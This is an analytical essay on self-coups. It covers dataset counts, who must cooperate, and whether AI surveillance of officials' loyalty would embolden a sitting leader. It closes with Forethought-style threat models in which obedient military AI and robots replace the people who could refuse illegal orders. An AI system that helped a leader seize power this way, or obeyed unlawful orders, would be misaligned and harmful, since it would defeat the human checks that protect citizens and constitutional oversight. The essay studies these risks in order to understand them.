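# Surveillance of elite and military loyalty as a sitting leader's advantage in a self-coup

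## What a self-coup is and whose cooperation it needs

In a self-coup, a sitting leader illegally seizes extra power or illegally extends their time in office. Political scientists also use the Spanish word *autogolpe*, which became common after 1992, when President Alberto Fujimori of Peru dissolved Congress, suspended the constitution and ruled by decree. Other leaders have tried something similar and failed, including President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea, who declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. His declaration lasted only a few hours.

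An incumbent, meaning the leader in office when the attempt is considered, already heads the army, the police and the ministries, so a self-coup needs no force from outside the state. It does need many people inside the state to carry out orders that some of them will recognise as unlawful. One claim about AI and political power is that the incumbent therefore mainly needs to foresee who will refuse or resist, and that AI monitoring of officials, officers and opposition leaders could make this possible. Judging this claim requires knowing which events count as self-coups and who is in a position to stop one.

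### Self-coups, ordinary coups and slow erosion

The word *coup* once meant roughly what *self-coup* means now. In *A Coup at the Capitol*, Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022) trace its first serious definition to the French scholar Gabriel Naudé, who in 1639 applied it to "bold and extraordinary acts" that princes take outside the law. Louis XIII's 1628 campaign against the Huguenots at La Rochelle was an example. After the French Revolution, writers began to use the word for attacks on rulers as well, and during the Cold War scholars narrowed it to soldiers removing governments. Most modern datasets still focus on the removal of a sitting executive. Monty and Donna Marshall, who compile a coup list for the Center for Systemic Peace, note "auto-coups" but state that they are "not considered coup events". This is one reason data on self-coups arrived late and remain patchy.

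Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022), in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, define a self-coup as a chief executive's effort to hold onto, consolidate or expand power by interfering with another branch of government or shutting it down. The act must be organised and illegal, and must involve coercion or the threat of it. In a self-coup, unlike a military coup, the president or prime minister starts the action, though soldiers may enforce it, and the target is a legislature, a court or an election result.

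Self-coups are harder to distinguish from slow erosion. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo uses the term *executive aggrandizement* for leaders who weaken the checks on their power bit by bit, often legally, through a compliant majority, emergency decrees or a referendum. This can produce the same result as a self-coup, and a leader can choose it instead. The two differ in what the leader asks of subordinates. An official who applies a new but formally valid law takes little personal risk, whereas in a self-coup the leader asks that official to break the law in force. Some cases are borderline. In 2017, Bolivia's courts approved a further term for President Evo Morales. John Chin and Joe Wright, two of the scholars behind the Colpus dataset of coups, explained in Asia Times in December 2024 that they left the episode off their list because the procedure was constitutional.

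### How many there have been

Published counts of self-coups range from 31 to 147 or 148, and reach 279 if gradual power grabs are included. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, made the most thorough attempt at a count, merging eight datasets and adding original research. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, compiled a narrower list, using the term "autocoups". Baturo and Tolstrup (2023), in *Incumbent takeovers*, used the broadest definition, which covers any event by which a ruling executive significantly reduces the constraints on their own power.

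| Source | What it counts | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsmith | Sudden, illegal power grabs in which the incumbent has a direct role | 1950–2022 | 147 |
| Estimate in the *Washington Post*, January 2021 | Self-coup attempts | 1946 to early 2021 | 148 (110 in autocracies, 38 in democracies) |
| Zhu | Extensions of tenure past the original limit, some by formally legal means | 1945–2023 | 83 (30 in democracies) |
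| Chin and Wright in Asia Times | Self-coups by democratically elected leaders only | 1945–2024 | 46 |
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | Self-coups in the Cline Center's coup data, recoded | 1951–2021 | 31 (9 in democracies) |
| Baturo and Tolstrup, as listed by Zhu | Sudden and gradual expansions of power | 1913–2019 | 279 |

The similar totals, 147 and 148, are weak evidence that the two lists contain the same events. The lists cover different periods, and Goldsmith reports that scholars do not agree even on where and when self-coups have happened. Another 90 incidents nearly met Goldsmith's criteria, so a slightly looser reading of "sudden" or "illegal" would raise the total substantially.

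Zhu's figure is lower because Zhu counts only attempts to stay in office longer. Starting from the 279 cases in the takeover data, Zhu removed 229 in which the leader gained power without trying to prolong the term, then added 33 new ones. Under this rule, Fujimori's closure of Congress in 1992 does not qualify by itself, and the autocoup begins with the 1993 constitution, which let Fujimori run again. Zhu also includes legal manoeuvres, such as Vladimir Putin's move to the Russian premiership in 2008, and in 37 of the 83 cases leaders made their own re-election legal. The sample is therefore awkward for studying who obeys an unlawful order, since it leaves out some of the clearest cases and includes many in which nobody had to send troops.

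The smallest total comes from Pion-Berlin and colleagues, who began with 943 events from the Cline Center and removed cases that looked more like ordinary coups. The Cline Center, a research centre at the University of Illinois, keeps the largest global registry of coups. The registry keeps growing as staff work through other people's lists. It held 975 events of all kinds in December 2022 and 1,161 in the February 2026 release.

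In all three lists that separate regime types, most self-coups occurred outside democracies. The lists differ much more on how often self-coups succeed in democracies. Chin and Wright put the success rate among democratically elected leaders at more than four in five. Pion-Berlin and colleagues find four successes in nine attempts under democracies, against 18 in 21 under dictatorships. Part of the gap comes from how success is defined. For ordinary coups, Powell and Clayton Thyne ask whether the plotters held power for at least seven days, but that test is useless for a leader who already held power. Pion-Berlin and colleagues ask whether the president achieved the stated goal, so they code President Nayib Bukele's armed entry into El Salvador's legislature in 2020 as a failure, although he kept the presidency and the army's support. Success rates may also be high partly because leaders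 who expect to fail mostly do not try.

### Whose action or inaction decides the matter

A president who steps outside the constitution loses the ordinary means of getting things done. Courts will not enforce the president's orders, legislatures will not comply voluntarily, and the president may not personally control any armed force. Presidents therefore "need co-conspirators", as Pion-Berlin and colleagues put it. The people whose cooperation matters fall into two groups, those whose inaction helps the self-coup and those whose inaction hurts it.

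A self-coup needs some people to act. Senior commanders must release troops. In Indonesia in 2001, President Abdurrahman Wahid declared a state of emergency to justify closing the legislature, but the armed forces would not back it, and he lost office. Unit commanders and soldiers must turn up and use force if someone resists. In 1992, Peru's army surrounded the congressional building with tanks and kept lawmakers out, which required crews willing to stay there. South Korea's troops deployed in 2024, but the military balked at using force to impose martial law, according to OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025). Police control entrances and streets and make arrests, and if they keep a parliament open, its members have a chance to vote.

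A self-coup also needs civilians, including ministers and senior officials who supply signatures and legal pretexts. After losing the 2020 election, Donald Trump pressed Justice Department officials to assert that there had been irregularities. He also pressed election officials in Georgia and Arizona to overturn the results there, but they did not. Trump then turned to Vice President Mike Pence, whose role in the count was largely ceremonial, and Pence also refused. In the Gambia in 2016, when President Yahya Jammeh disputed his election defeat, the electoral commission admitted some errors but found no irregularities large enough to change the outcome. An election official in that position can refuse to cooperate simply by continuing to certify the true count.

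Judges, legislators and opposition leaders are in a different position, because a self-coup can go ahead unless they act to stop it. Judges can declare the move unlawful. A few days after Bukele gave El Salvador's legislators an ultimatum, the Supreme Court ruled that it violated the constitution, and Bukele withdrew the threat even though he had military backing. That is hard to reconcile with the view of Pion-Berlin and colleagues that a president with such backing can easily annul any legal retaliation. Legislators can vote to end an emergency or remove the president if they can meet. In Seoul, 190 of the 300 members reached the chamber, and all of them voted to end martial law, including 18 of the 108 from Yoon's own party. Peru's Congress impeached President Pedro Castillo in December 2022 after a failed self-coup.

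Opposition leaders can hold their parties together in a vote and call supporters into the streets, even though they command neither troops nor courts. Chin and Wright observe that large crowds can make members of the military nervous enough to defect. Incumbents seem to take this danger seriously. Self-coup attempts in democracies involve attacks on opposition parties and their leaders much more often than emergency declarations like Yoon's, which occur in only about a quarter of attempts.

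Forecasting who will "not cooperate" means predicting two different things. For a colonel, a police officer or a minister, it means predicting refusal, which is failing to carry out an order that the self-coup needs, whether openly, by delaying or by doing the minimum. For a judge or a party leader, it means predicting whether that person will take an active and possibly dangerous step. Defection goes further than refusal, because the person joins the side that opposes the incumbent. Ecuador's armed forces both refused and defected in 2005. President Lucio Gutiérrez had tried to retire the entire high court and would not leave office after Congress voted to depose him. The armed forces withdrew their support and then escorted him out of the palace.

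Some of these people matter more than others. In the comparison by Pion-Berlin and colleagues, military backing distinguishes successful self-coups from failed ones. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, likewise treats at least tacit support from the security forces as a requirement.

### Commanding the state without being sure of it

People who plot against a government from below have to recruit in secret, and each new recruit may inform on the rest. States look for such plots and often find them. The Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) lists 188 "conspiracies", meaning coups thwarted before the plotters acted, among the 975 events then in its data, and that count includes only the plots that became known.

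An incumbent is in the opposite position. The intelligence services report to the leader, who can send orders down the normal chain of command, where they look much like any others. But the leader cannot be sure that people will obey a plainly illegal order. According to the political scientist Victor Menaldo, dictators' supporters are uncertain of their rulers' intentions, and dictators tend to distrust the organisations that brought them to power, including the military. Asking people beforehand whether they would obey is a poor remedy, because it reveals the plan to anyone inclined to stop it, and subordinates have strong reasons to say yes even if they would not obey. Social scientists call the second problem preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a view one does not hold, usually out of fear or for gain.

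Loyalty surveillance, the collection of information on officials, officers or politicians to judge whom they would support in a crisis, appears to offer a way around the problem. It differs from plot detection, although the same agency may do both with the same intercepted messages. Investigators looking for a plot seek evidence of an existing conspiracy, such as meetings, messages and perhaps weapons, and their suspicion is already true or false when they investigate. Analysts trying to predict refusal may have no conspiracy to find. An officer who would refuse may have conspired with nobody and never thought about the matter, because no one has yet given the order.

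Surveillance might have found little early sign that General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff under Trump, would distance himself from the president. On 1 June 2020 Milley walked with Trump across a square near the White House from which the authorities had just forcibly cleared peaceful protesters. His conduct that afternoon would have looked loyal. But the walk was itself a request for support, and it changed how Milley behaved. He came to believe that Trump had used it as political theatre, apologised publicly without clearing the speech with the White House, and by November was telling an audience that soldiers take no oath to "a tyrant or a dictator".

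An officer's attitude toward the president also doesn't determine whether he will obey. He may dislike the president and still obey out of habit or fear, or because the rest of the unit seems to be obeying. Another officer may admire the president but refuse because the order is illegal. The memorandum that the US service chiefs issued after the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol rested on the law and their oath, not on their opinion of Trump. Surveillance gathers evidence mostly about attitudes, associations and past conduct, while a self-coup depends on what people do in a few hours under orders they may never have received before. According to GIGA, loyalists of the South Korean president held key commands on the night of 3 December 2024, but opposition parties and civil society still stopped the attempt.

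## The argument that foreseeing refusal matters more than uncovering plots

The argument that foresight is the incumbent's main need starts from the difference between predicting refusal and uncovering a plot. In its strongest form it has six steps:

1. The incumbent already holds formal command of the army, the police and the ministries, and so does not have to capture them.
2. Resistance usually forms after the move, when people receive an order they think unlawful. Before that there may be no plot to find.
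3. A failed attempt ruins the leader.
4. A leader who cannot tell whether people will obey therefore holds back.
5. Anything that makes obedience easier to foresee makes an attempt likelier.
6. AI monitoring of officials, officers and opposition leaders makes obedience easier to foresee.

If every step holds, a security service that never uncovers a conspiracy could still remove the main thing keeping a leader within the law. The main recent works on AI and executive power contain parts of this argument, but none combines all six steps.

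### Where each step comes from

Formal command is the best-supported of a sitting leader's advantages. According to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy institute Forethought, the head of state is often also the formal head of the military. How much this helps a president depends on the army. *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* (Grewal 2024) examines Tunisia, where President Kais Saied froze parliament in July 2021 and soldiers shut the building on his orders. A Tunisian general told Grewal that refusing the order as unconstitutional "would have been intervention into the political arena".

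Grewal argues that weak, apolitical armies are the most likely to help with a self-coup, because they have learned to defer to civilians and, after long neglect, a president can win them over with small favours. Saied had made a military doctor health minister and promoted top officers to ranks that officers there had rarely held. More politicised armies, as in Guatemala, Indonesia and Brazil, were more willing to refuse. If Grewal is right, a leader could learn a fair amount from an army's history about how likely it is to obey, without reading anyone's messages.

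The step about late resistance is a reconstruction. No one in this literature defends it as a general rule, though several authors describe refusal in ways that fit it. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists the reasons why US officials may resist a president's orders. The law protects them from being fired for refusing to break it, a later president's prosecutors might charge them if they comply, and they have moral and political commitments of their own. An official acting alone can refuse for any of these reasons. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the US Justice Department, adds that civil servants may delay a directive, misinterpret it or not know what the president wants, and in that last case there is no plot for an investigator to find.

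The word "usually" is the weak point in this step, because supporting it requires a count of cases, and none of these authors provides one. Brazil in 2022 may be an exception. According to Grewal, US pressure reportedly persuaded the generals not to back President Jair Bolsonaro's attempts to cling to power. If so, they were probably moving toward refusal before any final order, in contacts that a well-placed listener might have picked up.

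Published research supports the view that leaders have good reason to fear ruin if a self-coup fails, but some counterexamples show that ruin is not certain. Pion-Berlin and colleagues describe the self-coup as risky and cite the political scientist Gretchen Helmke. She argues that presidents weigh the danger that the branch they attack will punish them through a court ruling, an impeachment or a vote of no confidence, and that a president who suffers such retaliation is finished. Wahid, Gutiérrez and Castillo all lost office. But Bukele kept his after the armed entry into El Salvador's legislature, and Trump, who left office in January 2021, won it back four years later.

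The evidence that poor odds of success deter attempts comes mainly from ordinary coups. Zhu estimated one statistical model of whether anyone attempts a coup and another of whether the attempt succeeds, linking the two because success can be observed only where someone tried. The anticipated likelihood of success significantly affected whether attempts took place. A sitting president's position differs from that of a plotting officer, so this finding supports the argument only by analogy. Forethought makes a similar assumption about leaders, suggesting that many may contemplate seizing power only if a clear opportunity arises.

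Zhu and Forethought both discuss the chance of success, which is different from uncertainty. A leader who is certain to fail also holds back, and more information would not encourage that leader. The step from "uncertainty deters" to "information encourages" therefore needs its own defence, and it too is a reconstruction. Whether it holds depends on how likely success seems to the leader at the outset, as a worked example can show.

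Of the writing on AI monitoring, Rozenshtein's comes closest to this argument. He describes how the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the second Trump administration, used a language model to sort federal employees' replies to a mass email. It later used AI to assess whether their work was essential, based on their accounts of their week. If AI can do that, Rozenshtein reasons, it "can assess tone, sentiment, loyalty, or dissent". He infers this from an easier task, and he does not apply it to a self-coup. His concern is ordinary presidential control of the bureaucracy, and he warns of an autocracy that arrives "not through a coup, but through code". He goes on to describe a model trained on the president's own preferences that checks every memo for alignment with them.

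Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes the boldest claim about detection in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that powerful AI might produce a complete list of everyone who disagrees with the government, even if their disagreement isn't explicit in anything they say or do. It could also "detect pockets of disloyalty forming" and help the government suppress them. Amodei is writing about whole populations, though, and does not discuss generals or ministers. He treats a regime's need for people to carry out its orders as a separate limit on repression, which AI would remove by doing their work.

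Forethought lists surveillance among the things that loyal AI systems could help a head of state do, but gives far more weight to replacing people than to predicting their behavior. It does ask who would go along with a coup, but in a form that the six steps do not cover. It suggests that a head of state could ask an AI adviser whether the military's AI systems, rather than its personnel, are loyal enough to support one.

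### What better information does to the decision

Suppose a successful self-coup is worth 1 to the leader, a failed one −4, and staying within the law 0. If the chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth *p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4 on average, which is above zero only if *p* exceeds 80%. At even odds, an attempt is worth −1.5 on average, so the leader holds back.

The leader now receives a report on whether the army and the ministries will go along. It is right 75% of the time, whether or not the support is there. If the odds were even beforehand, a favourable report raises the chance of success to 75%. This is still below the 80% needed, so the leader holds back with either result. If the report is right 90% of the time, a favourable one raises the chance to 90%, and an attempt is then worth 0.5 on average. The leader acts on favourable reports, which come half the time, and one attempt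 in ten fails.

The 80% threshold depends on how much the leader loses if the self-coup fails. If that loss were 9 instead of 4, the threshold would be 90%, and a favourable report that is right 90% of the time would only make the leader indifferent between acting and holding back. The prospect of ruin therefore gives the leader a reason to want information, but it also raises how accurate that information must be.

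Some leaders start out more confident. A leader who correctly puts the chance of success at 85% will act even without a report, and 15% of such attempts will fail. The table compares 400 of these leaders with 400 who have even odds, all receiving information of the same quality.

| Information | Attempts by 400 leaders at even odds | Attempts by 400 leaders at 85% | All attempts | Failed attempts |
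|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0 | 400 | 400 | 60 |
| Report right 75% of the time | 0 | 270 | 270 | 15 |
| Report right 90% of the time | 200 | 312 | 512 | 26 |

With the better report, leaders attempt more self-coups and fewer fail, so the number that succeed rises from 340 to 486. Anyone who judged the danger by the number of failures would wrongly conclude that it had fallen.

The weaker report instead reduces attempts by about a third. It is accurate enough for bad news to stop a confident leader, but not accurate enough for good news to embolden a doubtful one. Making obedience easier to foresee therefore makes an attempt more likely only among leaders who would otherwise hold back, and only when the information is good enough to change their decision. Among leaders who would otherwise go ahead, information can only prevent attempts.

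The standard is much harder to meet when support is unlikely. In the 2025 AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, calls active help from the US military in an executive coup "a really, really tall ask". Service members are strongly opposed to breaking the law and expect their colleagues to be as well. If the chance of support is one in ten, a favourable report from a source that is right 90% of the time raises it only to 50%. The leader would need a source that is right more than 97% of the time before acting made sense.

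The example also assumes that a leader loses nothing by staying within the law, but some leaders face defeat or prosecution if they do nothing. If that loss is 2, the threshold drops to 40%, and the leader at even odds acts without any report. Helmke's work, as Pion-Berlin and colleagues describe it, suggests that such cases matter, since self-coups become more likely when the stakes are high and when presidents believe, rightly or wrongly, that no deal with congress is available. Surveillance does not tempt a leader in that position to act, and an unfavourable report might even be the only thing that prevents the attempt.

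### Timing an attempt and targeting people

In the example, the leader uses information only to judge whether enough people will go along, and so whether to move now, later or never. This is the timing use of loyalty surveillance. A leader can also use surveillance for targeting, which means deciding which individuals to remove, pressure or keep away from important posts. Timing improves the leader's estimate of the chance of success without changing that chance, while targeting is an attempt to change it. Whether targeting can do so is a separate question.

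The two uses need different kinds of accuracy. If 70 of 100 officers would obey an unlawful order and 30 would refuse, an assessment could wrongly flag 20 of the obedient officers as likely refusers, wrongly pass 20 of the refusers as obedient, and still predict the correct total of 30 refusals. That would be enough for a leader who wanted only the total. But the list of names would be very inaccurate, because 20 of the 30 flagged officers would be loyal and 20 of the 30 real refusers would be missing.

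Errors about individual officers do not always cancel out. If every officer hides the same doubts for the same reason, the leader will overestimate the loyalty of all of them, and assessing more officers won't help. One commander near the capital may also matter more than fifty elsewhere, and when the outcome depends on five or six people, the leader needs to be right about each of them. In such cases, deciding when to act requires nearly as much accuracy about individuals as deciding whom to target.

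Drawing on political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Davidson argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side, so they act on what they think other soldiers will do. Two-thirds of an army may privately back one side and still go along with the other because they don't know they are the majority. Singh writes about military coups, but the same problem applies to self-coups. Even a perfect record of what each officer wants would not include what each will expect the others to do once the orders arrive.

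Published concern about AI focuses mostly on targeting. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that cheap data processing could allow the prosecution of political enemies on an unprecedented scale. It recommends secure communication for citizens because "It's hard to target and influence what you can't see". The list Amodei describes, of everyone who disagrees, would also be a targeting tool. He says that AI could gauge public sentiment, which is closer to timing, but he does not connect this with when a leader chooses to act. The argument that surveillance would tempt a hesitant leader to act depends mostly on timing, which these writers discuss least.

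### What AI would add to older forms of surveillance

Rulers have long kept files on their generals, so the argument needs a reason why AI would make a difference. The first possible reason is scale. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, note that states watched their citizens long before AI, but that AI dramatically reduces the money and labour needed to do so. Rozenshtein gives the example of Project Maven, a US military program that analyses video, with which 20 people can do work that once took 2,000. He argues that what DOGE did with the replies to one email would work equally well on every email, text message and memo in a federal workforce of nearly three million.

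Large-scale surveillance matters less at the top, because the ministers, senior commanders and party leaders whose choices can decide a self-coup may number a few hundred, and an ordinary security service can follow that many people with human staff. Reading all communications would add more among the junior officers, police and clerks who have to carry out the orders, because no secret police had the staff to follow them closely. The research on AI surveillance rarely deals with either group. The six systems that Sania and colleagues compare, including number-plate readers in the United States and facial recognition vans in Britain, are tools for watching or classifying people outside the state.

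AI could also combine data from different sources. US agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, issued in February 2026 during a dispute over the permitted uses of Anthropic's models, argues that powerful AI can assemble such scattered, individually harmless data into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. Amodei goes further in a later essay, writing that a surveillance AI could infer the "innermost details" of every citizen's life from widely available information.

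An officer's records might together show where the officer's sympathies lie, even if each record reveals little by itself. This would help a leader only if the records contain some sign of how the officer would respond to an unlawful order. Whether AI can predict that response is an empirical question that Amodei's essays do not settle, since they contain forecasts about powerful AI but no tests on officials or soldiers.

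The last addition is continuous updating. A paper file on General Milley, for example, would have gone out of date between his walk with Trump in June 2020 and his speech that November. A system that took in new messages every day might detect such a change within days. This addition is also a reconstruction, with little published support. Rozenshtein describes AI analysis of government data as continuous and imagines a model of the president's preferences that takes in each new speech and order, but he does not describe a running estimate of officers' loyalty.

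A running estimate of support would suit a leader waiting for the right moment, but it would also create a risk of acting on a false reading. If the support is not there and each reading has a 10% chance of wrongly suggesting that it is, the chance of at least one false favourable result over ten independent readings is about 65%. A leader willing to act on the first favourable reading would therefore probably launch an attempt that was going to fail, whereas weighing all ten together would show that most were unfavourable.

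## Four other accounts of what gives a sitting leader the advantage

In the argument for foresight, the leader's main unknown is whether officials and officers will refuse to go along. Other scholars attribute a sitting leader's advantage to catching conspirators, making success look certain, replacing people with machines, or taking power by legal steps too small to provoke refusal. Most of them were explaining something other than self-coups, and some of their evidence applies to self-coups better than the rest.

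### Catching conspirators

The case for plot detection starts from how dictators fall. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik listed the 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional process, such as an election or hereditary succession. He could establish how 303 of them fell.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
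|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders forced the leader out | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik defines insiders as anyone in the leader's inner circle, the government or the repressive apparatus, so not all of the 205 were removed by soldiers. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* cites a separate dataset with a similar proportion, 246 coups among 374 irregular exits. It also cites a finding that coups account for a smaller share, about a third, of all exits from power in autocracies when ordinary successions are included, though they are still the most common kind.

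A ruler facing those odds would want a security service mainly to find the ministers and generals who are already plotting. On this view, surveillance protects the leader against a coup, and any help it gives with a self-coup is secondary.

In Svolik's theory, most dictators cannot rule alone, so they share power with allies. No court will enforce this bargain, so the allies' only real protection is the threat to overthrow the dictator. Rebellion is dangerous, and even a little doubt about whether it would succeed makes the threat less credible, so the dictator can try to take some of the allies' power. A dictator who gets away with this several times may become too strong for anyone in the regime to challenge, as Stalin did. The theory implies that a surveillance service that reliably caught rebellions early would help a leader seize power, even if it could not forecast how a single officer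 would respond to an unlawful order.

The argument for foresight is that a leader's doubts protect the constitution. Svolik's theory implies that the allies' knowledge matters too, because their own doubts leave them exposed. Svolik argues that party committees and ruling councils that meet regularly can help, because members find out quickly if the leader is taking more than the agreed share. Surveillance that only the leader can read doesn't give allies this information.

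Accurate detection might also let a ruler punish fewer people. In *When Coups Win*, Capozza (2026) models coups as a coordination problem among elites and concludes that selective terror protects regimes while indiscriminate terror topples them. In the model, undecided elites know that the winner will purge the losers, so they act early instead of waiting to see who wins. A ruler who could tell conspirators from bystanders would presumably give the bystanders less reason to act early.

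Capozza also argues that plotters strike as soon as their chances justify the risk of hanging. The success rate of coups, which is close to one half, therefore reflects how much risk plotters will accept, regardless of how strong the government is. Incumbents succeed more often, in 86 of 106 autocoups between 1945 and 2020, according to Zhu's data in *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*. If incumbents chose in the same way, this higher rate would mean that they wait for better odds than plotters do. The figures fit the idea that leaders who doubt their chances hold back, but only loosely, because Capozza's model is about plotters and Zhu's autocoups include legal manoeuvres that carry little risk.

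Greitens, in *Dictators and their Secret Police* (2016), argues that an autocrat must choose whether to organise the internal security services against coups or against popular unrest. The safest arrangement against coups is several separate agencies that recruit from a narrow social group. A single, socially inclusive agency is better for dealing with unrest, since it gathers much better intelligence about the public. Ferdinand Marcos, who carried out a self-coup in the Philippines, had several intelligence and security units with no authority coordinating them, and about one security employee for every 1,120 people. East Germany's Stasi was a single agency with one officer for every 166 people.

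A leader attempting a self-coup has to worry about both commanders and crowds. If Greitens is right, a security apparatus designed to guard against commanders will be bad at predicting what opposition supporters will do. The claim about AI leaves out this trade-off because it groups officials, officers and opposition leaders under one monitoring effort. AI might reduce the trade-off by doing work that once took thousands of informants, but it would not by itself make rival agencies share what they find.

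The plot-detection view and the claim differ on whom the leader has to fear. Plotters want to remove the leader, but an officer who would refuse an unlawful order may not. In a dictatorship, a power grab can turn reluctant allies into plotters, and since most self-coups have taken place outside democracies, the view may cover a large share of cases. It fits elected presidents less well, because they may face few plotters and still have many subordinates who would refuse an unlawful order. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo 2016) reports that the probability that a democracy would face a coup attempt fell to a thirty-year low after 1995 and rose only slightly towards 2010.

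### Making success look certain

Plot detection and the argument for foresight both assume that an officer's loyalties largely determine what the officer does. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) is the main reason to doubt this. Singh analysed 471 coup attempts statistically and drew on 300 hours of interviews, according to the Naval War College's profile, *Naunihal Singh*. The attempts date from 1950 to 2000. Most of the book covers seven of them, in Ghana between 1967 and 1981, and the failed Soviet coup of August 1991.

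Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes the definition of such a game as a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". Singh rejects two familiar explanations of why coups succeed, that the stronger or more skilful side wins, as in a battle, and that the more popular side wins, as in an election. The book's formal model is the "battle of the sexes", a textbook game about a couple who want different evenings out but would both rather go together than apart. Officers may likewise disagree about who should rule but all want to avoid shooting at each other.

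The interviews are the most direct evidence. Most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh that their political beliefs had little to do with whom they backed. According to Orbach's summary in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers pushed officers towards the side more likely to win. The statistics are more open to interpretation. Senior generals succeed more often than middle-ranking or junior officers, which Singh attributes to their greater influence over what the rest of the army believes. But generals also usually command more troops, so the pattern alone does not rule out the battle explanation.

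If Singh is right, an incumbent's advantage lies in being the expected winner. In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes how this normally protects a government. Officers may hate the government and still arrest anyone who moves against it, because they expect their colleagues to do the same. A self-coup puts this advantage at risk because officers can no longer obey both the leader and the law. They will probably carry out the president's order if they expect each other to do so. But if they expect each other to stand by the constitution, as Davidson believes US service members do, the president is in the position of a challenger.

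Several of Singh's cases suggest that a leader might gain little from knowing officers' private opinions. Richard Ngo retells some of them in *Power Lies Trembling* (2025), an essay partly on Singh's book. By 1978 essentially all of Ghana's senior officers wanted to remove the head of state, Ignatius Acheampong. At first they did nothing, because they could not establish that they agreed without meeting, and a meeting without him would have looked suspicious. Then Acheampong sent a general a letter criticising the command structure. The general used it as a pretext for a series of meetings, which ended in a bloodless coup. Even if Acheampong had known every commander's opinion of him, he could not have told from that how long they would keep obeying him.

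Jerry Rawlings, a low-ranking Ghanaian soldier, later took power with fewer than a dozen armed troops. The government already knew he was a threat and had broadcast warnings about him, with pleas not to cooperate with him. In Ngo's account, these broadcasts made the government look weak, and they seem to have helped Rawlings.

In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz highlights the puzzle that the Soviet coup failed even though all the high-level officers supported it. Anyone who had measured those officers' loyalty beforehand would have predicted success. But Boris Yeltsin reached the Russian parliament, and his side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were elderly men whose soldiers were leaving them. According to Orbach, the plotters cancelled their attack on the parliament at the last moment because they were almost certain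 that their troops would disobey. This also supports the case for foresight, because doubt about obedience stopped the plotters. It is hard to know whether the troops would have refused.

Singh's critics think he dismisses loyalty too quickly. Orbach points to the attempt to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, when both sides assumed that soldiers would not turn against him while he lived. Once Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, even some of the conspirators' supporters began to desert. In Tokyo in February 1936, rebel officers had sympathisers among the generals until the emperor ordered the army to put down the rising. Rabinowitz finds a counterexample in Singh's own material, from Ghana in 1967, where the plotters controlled the flow of information but still failed because loyal mid-level officers arrested them.

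Loyalty matters in these cases too, though surveillance would not always be useful for assessing it. German and Japanese officers predicted each other's behaviour from publicly known allegiances, such as reverence for the emperor, which could be identified without surveillance. Less public attitudes may be a worse guide to behaviour. The Good Authority reviewer had once judged a future coup in Lesotho unlikely because surveys showed that an overwhelming majority of its citizens rejected military rule. After Singh objected, citing Mali, the reviewer agreed that earlier opinion about military rule was no guide to later support for a coup.

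The larger difficulty is scope, because Singh studied coups from within the military. Seven of the eight detailed cases come from one African country, which leads Orbach to wonder whether the findings reflect African conditions. Orbach and Rabinowitz both mention Turkey in 2016, where rebels seized television stations but still lost. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's phone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. Singh includes one self-coup, Acheampong's purge of mid-level officers and centralisation of power in 1975. Rabinowitz calls it an odd choice that gives the theory only nominal support, since most scholars would not count such a purge as a coup. Applying the theory to incumbents is therefore reasonable, but it is mostly extrapolation.

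Singh argues instead that officers' expectations of each other decide the outcome. Loyalty surveillance might pick up some of these expectations, because officers exchange rumours and sound each other out. But expectations can reverse within hours, and numerical models of officers following one another illustrate how a small change can spread through a whole army. The two views overlap in that a leader with good grounds for confidence is less likely to hesitate, and hesitation contributed to the Soviet plotters' failure.

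### Replacing the people who could refuse

Officers' loyalties and expectations matter only while a leader depends on officers. In a report for Forethought, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could end this dependence. Even dictators now need soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and a workforce to keep the economy going, which spreads power through society. AI systems that surpass human experts, and robots that can do a soldier's physical work, would let a leader manage without most of these people. The report describes human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check throughout history, but machines could lack this reluctance.

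Forethought expects pressure for AI systems to follow the law, especially in armies and governments, and does not assume they will be loyal to a leader by default. But it gives several reasons why that pressure might fail. A head of state who is also the formal commander of the armed forces can make a respectable case that military AI systems should obey the commander. Designers will find it hard to specify what a system should do when authorities disagree about what is legal. In a war or another emergency, few people may be checking the systems.

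One of the report's scenarios combines these. During a tense rivalry with another country, a military buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. When Forethought wrote, military AI simply followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for keeping within the law. If armies keep using AI that simply follows instructions but remove the operators, no one will be left who could refuse an illegal order.

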